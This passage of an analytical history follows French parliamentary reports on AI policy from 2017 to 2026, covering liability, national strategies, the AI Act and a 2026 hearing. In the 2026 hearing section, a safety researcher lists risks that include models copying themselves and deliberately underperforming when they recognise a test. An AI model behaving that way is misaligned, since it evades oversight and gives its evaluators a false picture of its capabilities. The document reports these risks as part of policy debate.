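In France, the lawyer Alain Bensoussan was campaigning for robots to have legal personality. His draft charter gave them a right to dignity, though this covered only the personal data they stored. De Ganay and Gillot asked whether the legal person would be the robot or its AI, since the software might move from one body to another. They compared this with the medieval doctrine of the king's two bodies. Their stronger objection was the practical one that making the robot responsible might free its manufacturer from responsibility.

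The rapporteurs were probably right to refuse robots legal personality, because compulsory insurance can give an accident victim one clear defendant without creating a new kind of person. A robot with legal personality and its own insurance would also provide one, and it would not need to be conscious, just as a company does not. European law has not created such a status since the report.

The rapporteurs' own charter would have set rules for relations between people and machines. It would have limited how closely robots and chatbots could imitate living beings, and ensured that citizens always knew whether they were dealing with a machine or a human. It could also have called for a ban on killer robots, although the rapporteurs thought arms treaties were a better place for one. They wanted the charter to be international if possible and European otherwise.

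Some people in France wanted to go much further than the European Parliament. AFCIA, the French association against AI, considered research aimed at superhuman AI "illegitimate and dangerous" and thought only a worldwide ban could prevent disaster. At the end of 2016 the economist Jacques Attali called for a moratorium on AI technologies, which de Ganay said had greatly surprised the rapporteurs. The rapporteurs' argument about competitiveness is a good one against a French ban, but not against a worldwide one, because France would lose no ground if every country stopped. The better objections to a worldwide ban are that it would be hard to enforce and would sacrifice the benefits of AI, and the strength of both depends on how large the danger is.

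### From France IA to the Villani report

Two junior ministers, Thierry Mandon and Axelle Lemaire, launched France IA on 20 January 2017, when the Office's inquiry was nearly over. Seven working groups of researchers and companies contributed to a plan, which the government announced on 21 March, a week after the Office's vote. The plan included a bid for a European research project worth about a billion euros, a programme to attract and keep researchers, and shared research infrastructure. It also set a five-year target of investing more than 25 million euros in each of ten French start-ups.

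De Ganay and Gillot complained that France IA came too late. The government had already finished the ten-year strategies for research and higher education that a 2013 law had led it to prepare. The rapporteurs still wanted the plan to continue, and hoped it would succeed more clearly than the state's computing plans of 1966 and 1985.

*Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Hindi, Janin et al., 2017), a working group's report on the economic and social effects of AI, argued that the value lay much more in the data used to train a system than in the algorithm, which developers often published openly. The group expected AI to transform many more jobs than it abolished. It had only two months and admitted that it could offer no more than a few insights. In *Les hauts et les bas du plan France Intelligence Artificielle*, the consultant Ezratty (2017) pointed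 out that France had few industrial companies specialising in AI, a weakness that no working group could fix.

After the elections of spring 2017, the new prime minister, Édouard Philippe, gave Cédric Villani six months, from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018, to prepare a strategy for France and Europe. De Ganay and Gillot had worked for about as long, but Villani had a full-time team of seven, and thousands of citizens contributed to his inquiry. Three members of his team, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin, had been rapporteurs of the France IA working group on economic and social effects. The Villani report is therefore more directly connected to France IA than to the Office's inquiry.

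President Emmanuel Macron announced the national strategy at the end of March 2018. He promised 1.5 billion euros of public money by 2022, or about 300 million a year. The 2017 report had used Bertrand Braunschweig's estimate of 100 million a year from public and private sources together.

The two reports differ most on data. De Ganay and Gillot wanted large labelled databases for researchers and prize competitions. Villani (2018) devoted the first of his report's six parts to an economic policy built around data. He wanted companies to pool their data and the state to open some privately held data case by case. This is much closer to the view of Hindi and colleagues that data is the source of economic power.

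The two reports' proposals for research centres differ mainly in scale. The 2017 report asked for at least one centre of excellence and at most three, whereas Villani proposed a national network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, starting with a call for projects. He also wanted a supercomputer for research and better pay for researchers, especially early in their careers. De Ganay and Gillot had also worried about losing talent but had suggested only unspecified "protections". Villani was generally more willing to set targets, such as tripling the number of people trained in AI and having women make up 40% of students on digital courses.

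Both reports called for a national body on AI ethics. The Villani report also called for audits of AI systems and an assessment of their risk of discrimination, which would give such a body specific systems to examine as well as principles.

Villani also agreed with de Ganay and Gillot about superintelligence. In his introduction, he referred to the "myth of the Singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake people, and observed that AI developers were themselves promoting such ideas. His chapter on ethics has a section on staying in control, but it covers predictive policing and lethal autonomous weapons. De Ganay and Gillot had left out military uses but at least discussed strong AI.

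### Reception

Little evidence survives of how the 2017 report was received, and most of it comes from politicians. Official circles knew of the inquiry before the Office voted. The CSNP, another parliamentary body, is responsible for digital and postal affairs. Its booklet for a February 2017 colloquium, *Intelligence Artificielle* (2017), mentioned the inquiry as a sign that others had also seen the subject's importance.

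The most important acknowledgement came from Villani, who listed the parliamentary report in his foreword among the "excellent sources" with which his team had started, alongside the work of France IA, the data protection authority CNIL and the official employment council. This is good evidence that his team used the report, but he did not credit it with any particular recommendation.

Later remarks in the Office about the 2017 report were friendly. When Villani, the Office's first vice-president, presented his own report there, the Office's president, Gérard Longuet, recalled the work of de Ganay and Gillot, according to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle*, Villani praised the quality of the 2017 report with de Ganay in the room. This was partly courtesy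 between colleagues. In 2024 OPECST described its new report on AI as a continuation of the work it began in 2017.

None of these people discussed the report's arguments, and their praise reveals little about what journalists or AI researchers thought. Early reactions to the Villani report were not much more probing. Ezratty collected statements from French start-ups, found some of them bland, and predicted that dissenting opinions would come later.

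### What became of the proposals

Several things de Ganay and Gillot asked for now exist, but in most cases their report is not the most likely reason.

In 2019 the government chose four interdisciplinary AI institutes (3IA), in Paris, Grenoble, Nice and Toulouse. They came from the network proposed in the Villani report. Villani knew the 2017 report, so it may have influenced them indirectly. But France IA had also planned to identify or create an interdisciplinary centre, and Villani's team included people who had worked on it. Toulouse was an obvious choice even without the rapporteurs' praise for its robotics laboratory.

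In December 2019, France set up a pilot committee on digital ethics under its existing bioethics committee. A permanent committee replaced it in 2024. This resembles the national ethics body in proposal 4, but it is an advisory committee, whereas the rapporteurs had imagined an institute with corporate funding. Others had already proposed similar bodies. The machinery manufacturers' association SYMOP had called for a national committee on robot ethics, and the researchers Max Dauchet and Laurence Devillers had suggested one for AI during the hearings. Devillers later sat on the pilot committee.

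Computing became compulsory for all pupils in the first year of the general and technological lycée in September 2019, and pupils could choose it as a specialism the following year. This largely meets proposal 12. But the council that drafts school curricula had been working on a computing course since 2015, as the rapporteurs noted.

The law has changed most at the European level. The AI Act of 2024 is far more extensive than anything in the 2017 report, but it includes several of the rapporteurs' ideas. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

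| Idea in the 2017 report | Rule in the AI Act | Start date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| People know when they face a machine | Systems that interact with people must disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Activity logs | High-risk systems must record events automatically | 2 August 2026, or 2027 for AI in regulated products |
| Emergency stop | A human overseer must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure | As for logs |
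| Transparency | Providers of high-risk systems must give users enough information to interpret the results | As for logs |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The table therefore gives the earliest dates for high-risk systems. The proposal did not delay the duty to disclose that a system is AI.

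The Act's transparency rule is more modest than the aim of de Ganay and Gillot, who wanted researchers to solve the problem of opacity. It requires providers to describe a system's purpose, accuracy and limits, which they can do without being able to explain why a neural network reached a particular decision.

The resemblance is close, but it is weak evidence of influence. The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 had already recommended recorders and kill switches for robots, and it is a much more likely source for a European law. Raja Chatila, Catelijne Muller and Nozha Boujemaa, whose work de Ganay and Gillot discussed, later sat on the Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines preceded the Act. But they brought their own ideas to that group and did not need the French report as a source.

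The Act partly vindicates proposal 1. Its rules are European, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. It is also closer to European machinery law, under which manufacturers certify most products themselves, than to the medicine-style authorisation in the rapporteurs' footnote. But it imposes the kind of compliance costs on companies that the rapporteurs warned about.

Legislators have also filled some of the gaps in liability. In 2021 France made manufacturers criminally liable for certain offences that occur while an automated system is driving a car. A European directive of 2024 defines software as a product, so its makers can be liable for defects even if they were not at fault. The directive also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Commission abandoned a separate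 directive on AI liability in 2025. Victims had some law to rely on before the 2024 directive, but it took more than seven years to settle a question that the rapporteurs had described quite clearly.

Jean-Yves Le Déaut's idea of an international convention also has a counterpart in the AI treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council had earlier drawn up the Oviedo convention on biomedicine. In 2017 Le Déaut was preparing a report on AI and human rights for its parliamentary assembly, which gave him a more direct route to the organisation than the Office's fifteen proposals did.

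## The Office's work on generative AI

De Ganay and Gillot had wanted the Office to keep following AI, but it needed a new referral to write another report. The referral came in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, as the Office celebrated its fortieth anniversary. On the initiative of their presidents, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Gérard Larcher, the governing bureaus of the Assemblée nationale and the Senate made the request jointly. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), the minutes of the meeting that adopted the resulting report, describes this procedure as rare.

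The Office appointed two deputies and two senators from four political groups as rapporteurs. Alexandre Sabatou was a deputy for the far-right Rassemblement national, Patrick Chaize a senator for Les Républicains and Corinne Narassiguin a Socialist senator. The fourth, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat in the July 2024 elections and could not sign the report, because only sitting members may do so. Her departure left no rapporteur from President Macron's party, which may have made it easier to criticise his AI strategy.

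On 26 March 2024, midway through the inquiry, the Office and the Senate's foresight delegation heard the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, chair of the board of the École normale supérieure, who had led a government commission on AI. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024), they wanted 5 billion euros of public funding a year for five years, when France had committed about 3 billion over eight years. Aghion said that French companies that adopted AI later created more jobs than they cut. This is limited evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, and a study with three or four years of hindsight must mostly describe AI from before ChatGPT.

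Sabatou asked whether even 25 billion euros would be enough to compete with the American giants, and whether some matters, such as data, should stay purely French. Bouverot answered that the sums involved were a reason to act at the European level.

### How the rapporteurs explained language models

Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) began the summary of *ChatGPT, et après ?* with a parody of the *Communist Manifesto* in which AI is the spectre haunting the world. They thought AI fed "irrational fears" as much as inflated expectations, and they sought to counter both by explaining the technology. The first part of the full report explains it in almost 120 pages.

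The rapporteurs divided AI into two families. Symbolic AI applies logical rules to deduce conclusions. Connectionist AI, which includes ChatGPT, finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data. The rapporteurs nicknamed it "super-statistics".

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Tokens that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. The Transformer, a design from 2017, then uses an attention mechanism to adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it. For example, the French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the model uses the neighbouring words to distinguish between them. The model learns from raw text without human labels. Developers then refine this "foundation model" with chosen examples and alignment, and build an application such as ChatGPT on top of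 it. The distinction between model and application matters in law because the AI Act has one set of rules for uses and another for the most powerful models.

Stéphane Piednoir, the Office's president and a former mathematics teacher, thanked the rapporteurs for the passages on scalar products, which he said had brought back good memories.

The rapporteurs expected the next advances to come partly from combining the two families, because connectionist systems make things up and their answers are hard to explain. Adapting Rabelais, they wrote that "AI without logic is only an illusion of intelligence". They also named agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, as the main innovation of 2024.

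### The risks

Dependence on foreign firms came first among the risks and shaped most of the rapporteurs' recommendations, although they grouped the risks without formally ranking them. American companies dominated research, Nvidia supplied the processors, and two-thirds of the world's chips came from Taiwan. The rapporteurs feared that France would become a "digital colony".

The rapporteurs next considered political manipulation. Faked pictures and false stories existed before generative AI, but it produces convincing ones instantly and in bulk. The rapporteurs thought compulsory watermarks would help but would be hard to enforce. They also warned that AI makes it easier to write malicious software and steal data.

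The rapporteurs' most unusual worry was that AI would make thought uniform. They made the familiar and probably fair complaint that models trained mainly on English-language material spread American culture. They also feared that, because connectionist AI generalises from examples, its spread would lead everyone on the planet to reason by induction and neglect deduction. Neither their summary nor their presentation to the Office gave evidence for this. It is also hard to see how it would happen, since a person who reads a chatbot's answer sees an ordinary argument and not the statistics behind it. Narassiguin supported a related worry about attention spans with the popular claim that goldfish can concentrate for eight seconds and millennials for nine, which has no sound research behind it.

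The rapporteurs found intellectual property law unclear both on training models with protected works and on protecting what the models produce. Without reform, judges would settle these questions case by case, while artists and companies carried the financial risk. The rapporteurs also saw a consensus that AI would transform jobs more than replace them, though studies disagreed about how much.

In the summary, they described AI's environmental impact as considerable, growing and a threat to climate targets. But when the deputy Joël Bruneau asked about ChatGPT's energy use, Chaize replied that there were no serious studies yet, which, if true, means the summary is too confident.

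### A strategy "without a pilot"

The rapporteurs sharply criticised French policy. The government had quickly dropped France IA, the plan that de Ganay and Gillot had hoped would continue. The strategy that followed the Villani report had funded supercomputers and four research institutes, but the Court of Auditors had found in 2023 that France was still losing ground internationally. The national coordinator for AI had no real authority, and the post had repeatedly been vacant. The rapporteurs concluded that no one was directing the strategy and that it followed the government's announcements and events.

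The rapporteurs illustrated the gap in computing power with Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. After its extension it would have 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 in a single installation, almost seventy times as many. In May 2024 Macron had announced 400 million euros for nine AI clusters, but the rapporteurs put the total that Aghion and Bouverot's commission wanted at 27 billion and thought France was unlikely to find the money.

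The Office compared France's strategy with seventeen others, six in the European Union and eleven elsewhere, and borrowed several ideas from them. Finland was its model for public education, and Spain for building databases around a national language and culture. It admired the Netherlands for a coalition of employers, universities and research centres with seven regional hubs. Dutch researchers could also spend three to five years in a company and then return to a university. According to Narassiguin, the Dutch had realised that they could not compete with OpenAI or Nvidia and had chosen to focus on niches instead.

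The rapporteurs also counted about ten plans for the global governance of AI, which they thought was far too many. The plans came from bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the G7, the BRICS group and the World Economic Forum.

### The eighteen recommendations

The first five recommendations were for the AI summit that France would host in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the rest concerned national policy.

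| No. | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Treat AI as a whole and give up an approach "exclusively" about risks |
| 2 | Put global governance under a single organisation, the UN |
| 3 | Begin a global framework covering the whole industry, drawing on OECD and EU work |
| 4 | Announce a cooperation programme with at least Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain |
| 5 | Involve Parliament in organising the summit |
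| 6 | Build an independent French or European industry at every stage from chips to applications |
| 7 | Give AI policy clear goals, resources and evaluation |
| 8 | Steer that policy from the highest level of government |
| 9 | Teach AI to pupils, students, workers and the public |
| 10 | Support its introduction at work, mainly through continuing training |
| 11 | Open a national dialogue on AI with employers and unions |
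| 12 | Mobilise French AI companies and researchers, with regional hubs |
| 13 | Renew Confiance.ai, a joint programme of industry and researchers on trustworthy AI |
| 14 | Support public research across disciplines and technologies |
| 15 | Defend French interests in setting technical standards |
| 16 | Keep control of French-language cultural data and build databases from it |
| 17 | Reform intellectual property law for generative AI |
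| 18 | Have the Office monitor and evaluate government AI policy |

Recommendation 6 is the most ambitious and the least plausible. The rapporteurs described an industry of about ten stages, in which an American company dominates the chips and American and Chinese firms are far ahead elsewhere. But they said France need not rival the two powers, because a good AI at home is better than a very good one abroad. The recommendation on Confiance.ai is the most modest and realistic. The programme cost 3.75 million euros a year until it ended in 2024, and the rapporteurs thought it had worked.

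### Reservations at the adoption meeting

The Office adopted the report unanimously on 28 November 2024, although only ten of its 36 members were present. Daniel Salmon, a Green senator, voted for it but disliked recommendation 1, which he thought might suggest that the Office wanted to hide the risks. Piednoir replied that the rapporteurs had not neglected the risks. The word "exclusively" supports his reply, but Salmon's concern was reasonable because the earlier summits had been the main international meetings about AI safety.

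Salmon also objected to treating the spread of AI as inevitable, since governments had set limits on genetics. Bruneau asked whether AI was still a tool if it could come to control itself. Narassiguin thought it was a tool for now, but said the question would arise again with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. She wanted to keep a human in the loop.

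The rapporteurs disagreed openly about sovereignty. Narassiguin thought it more sensible to pursue it at the European level while making France as strong as possible within Europe. Sabatou wanted France to do as much as possible by itself and pointed to its high-speed trains and nuclear power stations. The wording "French or European" in recommendation 6 allows for both positions.

### What changed since 2017

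Chaize called the 2017 report "pioneering" and said he and his colleagues had wanted to extend it with "a rational analysis". Narassiguin cited the report on the need to make AI as transparent and safe as possible.

The Office's later work was less dismissive of existential risk. De Ganay and Gillot had called imminent superintelligence a fantasy, whereas Narassiguin called AGI "uncertain and distant", which the published summary shortened to "uncertain". Sabatou and colleagues spent about eleven pages of the full report on the subject. They wrote in a heading that AGI is possible but not certain, which makes existential risk less probable still. This is correct if the catastrophe requires AGI, but the probability of AGI is only an upper limit on the risk, which could still be very large if AGI were 90% likely.

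In their summary, the rapporteurs illustrated the debate with Musk, who fears AGI, and Yann LeCun, who thinks current AI is very far from it. Musk is easy to dismiss because he runs an AI company and wants to connect human brains to machines. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, would have been a better choice to oppose him. Sabatou recalled in 2026 that Bengio had told the rapporteurs AGI might arrive very soon.

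Narassiguin also used Musk's conduct to argue against a moratorium. She said that he had called for one while investing heavily to catch up, and that a ban was impossible because any company anywhere could invest in AI. Her suspicion of Musk is fair but has no bearing on whether a pause would be wise. Her claim about companies fits badly with the report, which describes an industry that depends on one chip supplier and on factories in Taiwan. Few companies can train the largest models, so governments could probably limit those models more easily than she suggested, provided that the United States and China agreed to it.

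Like the 2017 report, the rapporteurs preferred international rules and feared regulating too soon. The AI Act was law by then, and they called it complex and "not very conducive to innovation". Sabatou wanted to regulate uses rather than the technology, and he preferred the UN to the European Union because he thought early rules handicapped French companies. But Narassiguin expected no binding global framework in the short term, so in practice Sabatou's preference would mean few rules for some time. She also viewed European law more favourably. She said companies complained about it but were rather glad to have a standard that let them show customers their products were safe.

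The 2017 rapporteurs had taken Airbus as their model for industry. Narassiguin thought an "Airbus of AI" made no sense in a field that moved so fast, and preferred a network of companies and laboratories. Sabatou, however, cited Airbus as proof that European countries could succeed together.

The Office's advice on public education changed least. It still considered demystifying AI a "necessary" first step, but now to help people adopt the technology as well as to reassure them. The rapporteurs had also become more cautious about children. In San Francisco they met EveryoneAI, a foundation whose researchers had found that young children who swam with whales in virtual reality later believed they had really done it. Narassiguin warned that AI could become a crutch if schools introduced it too early.

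The eighteen recommendations include no equivalent of several 2017 proposals, including those on emergency stops, activity logs, measures for women in research and monitoring of alarmist portrayals of AI. Recommendations on sovereignty, copyright and French-language data largely replaced them.

### Reasoning models and world models

In May 2025, the Office's scientific council discussed researchers' use of AI, according to OPECST's *Conclusions de la réunion du 15 mai 2025* (2025). The Office held a public hearing, "Where is AI going?", on 2 April 2026. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026) records that Piednoir called the hearing because some developments had come faster than the Office had imagined. In November 2024, Sabatou had passed on LeCun's view that generative AI was reaching a ceiling, but he opened the hearing's first round table by saying that most tests showed exponential progress.

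Much of that progress came from reasoning models, which write out a long intermediate text before answering and break a hard problem into easier ones. Laurent Simon of the University of Bordeaux compared this to a novel in which a character sets out his thoughts. He said it was not reasoning in the strict sense, because a model can reach a correct conclusion through false steps. Raja Chatila, a witness in 2017 and now a member of the scientific council, called the apparent reasoning a kind of illusion. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria said that in mathematics the models had nonetheless gone from the level of a student to that of a researcher in a year, and that some of his colleagues could complete in hours proofs that would once have taken weeks.

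Simon wanted to make the results reliable by dividing the work. The language model would translate a question into formal symbols, the user would check the translation, and conventional software would then derive an answer with a proof. The philosopher Daniel Andler, also on the scientific council, thought this revived an ambition that symbolic AI had failed to achieve fifty years earlier. Simon conceded that nobody can represent the whole world formally, but thought this was possible for precise questions such as drug interactions. For example, according to Gerbeau, leading mathematicians such as Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao were already combining AI with proof assistants, which are programs that check whether a proof is correct.

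World models are a different approach, which Jean Ponce of the École normale supérieure had worked on with LeCun. A world model is meant to learn from sensory data how its surroundings behave, such as how a stone falls or what happens when a robot moves left. LeCun's design predicts a simplified representation of the data, rather than the data itself as a language model does, to leave out irrelevant detail. Ponce said that it had worked on relatively simple robotic tasks and that planning remained a further step. He also corrected the 2024 report, saying that industry did not dominate AI research in computer vision or robotics, although academic laboratories struggled to afford the computing for language models.

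When Sabatou asked whether "frugal" AI, which uses smaller models and less energy, was just an excuse for Europe's lack of money, every speaker on the panel said no. Only small models fit inside a phone or a drone, and Gerbeau described robotics algorithms that could cut computing costs a hundredfold. But Simon said that a model must first learn language from enormous amounts of text, and that this stage cannot be frugal. If French companies make small models by shrinking large American or Chinese ones, they will save energy but still depend on foreign models.

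Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gave the fullest account of the dangers. He listed manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. He said biosecurity experts thought AI had already made an artificial pandemic five times as likely. The experimental evidence is less alarming, at least for slightly older systems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues found that AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. Grimonpont wanted strict enforcement of existing law, safety conditions on public investment, and a binding treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

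Narassiguin acknowledged afterwards that existential risks remained "very present" and that people had somewhat set them aside to concentrate on nearer ones. Piednoir recalled that when the rapporteurs presented the 2024 report, someone had mentioned a video about a paperclip factory whose AI causes a disaster. Chatila said it showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir called it a caricature. Neither addressed the argument about mistaken goals that such stories illustrate.

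Sabatou and Narassiguin presented seven recommendations from the hearing on 30 April, none of which specifically concerned loss of control. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026), they supported links between researchers and companies, varied basic research, frugal AI, better measurement of AI's climate impact, training, action against employees' unauthorised use of AI, and strict compliance with French and European rules. Narassiguin called the European framework one of the most advanced in the world and wanted penalties for companies that broke it, a clear change of emphasis from the complaints of 2024.

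Two deputies thought the rapporteurs had avoided the political question. Arnaud Saint-Martin described a data centre under construction in his constituency, funded with 35 billion euros from Abu Dhabi, that would eventually use as much energy as the Flamanville nuclear plant produces. He doubted that this was sovereignty. Maxime Laisney wanted politicians and citizens to have a say in which technologies to develop. Sabatou replied that the field changed too quickly to choose technologies in advance, and that use would guide the choice.

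### What came of the recommendations

About sixty countries signed the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The summit covered much more than safety, as recommendation 1 had asked. But Macron had chosen its five themes, including culture and the future of work, before the Office voted, so the rapporteurs were largely asking for what was already planned. The summit did not put global governance of AI under the UN alone.

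Officials at the April 2026 hearing described several French measures close to the recommendations. The nine clusters existed, but Macron had announced them six months before the report. AI Factory France, which began in 2025 under a European programme, gives researchers and companies access to computing power, data and technical help. The Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI") plan, launched in July 2025, promotes French products already in use in businesses. Both fit recommendations 10 and 12, though nobody at the hearing credited the Office with either.

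An Ipsos survey in December 2025 found that only 21% of employees, and 16% of those in small firms, had taken a course on AI. The Senate's culture committee was still discussing the use of copyrighted works the day before the hearing.

The Office itself acted on recommendation 18, since Sabatou presented the hearing as part of its continuing attention to AI. But the hearing lasted one morning, which Narassiguin said at the end was not enough to cover the subject. The rapporteurs had asked for much more, a regular evaluation of government policy.
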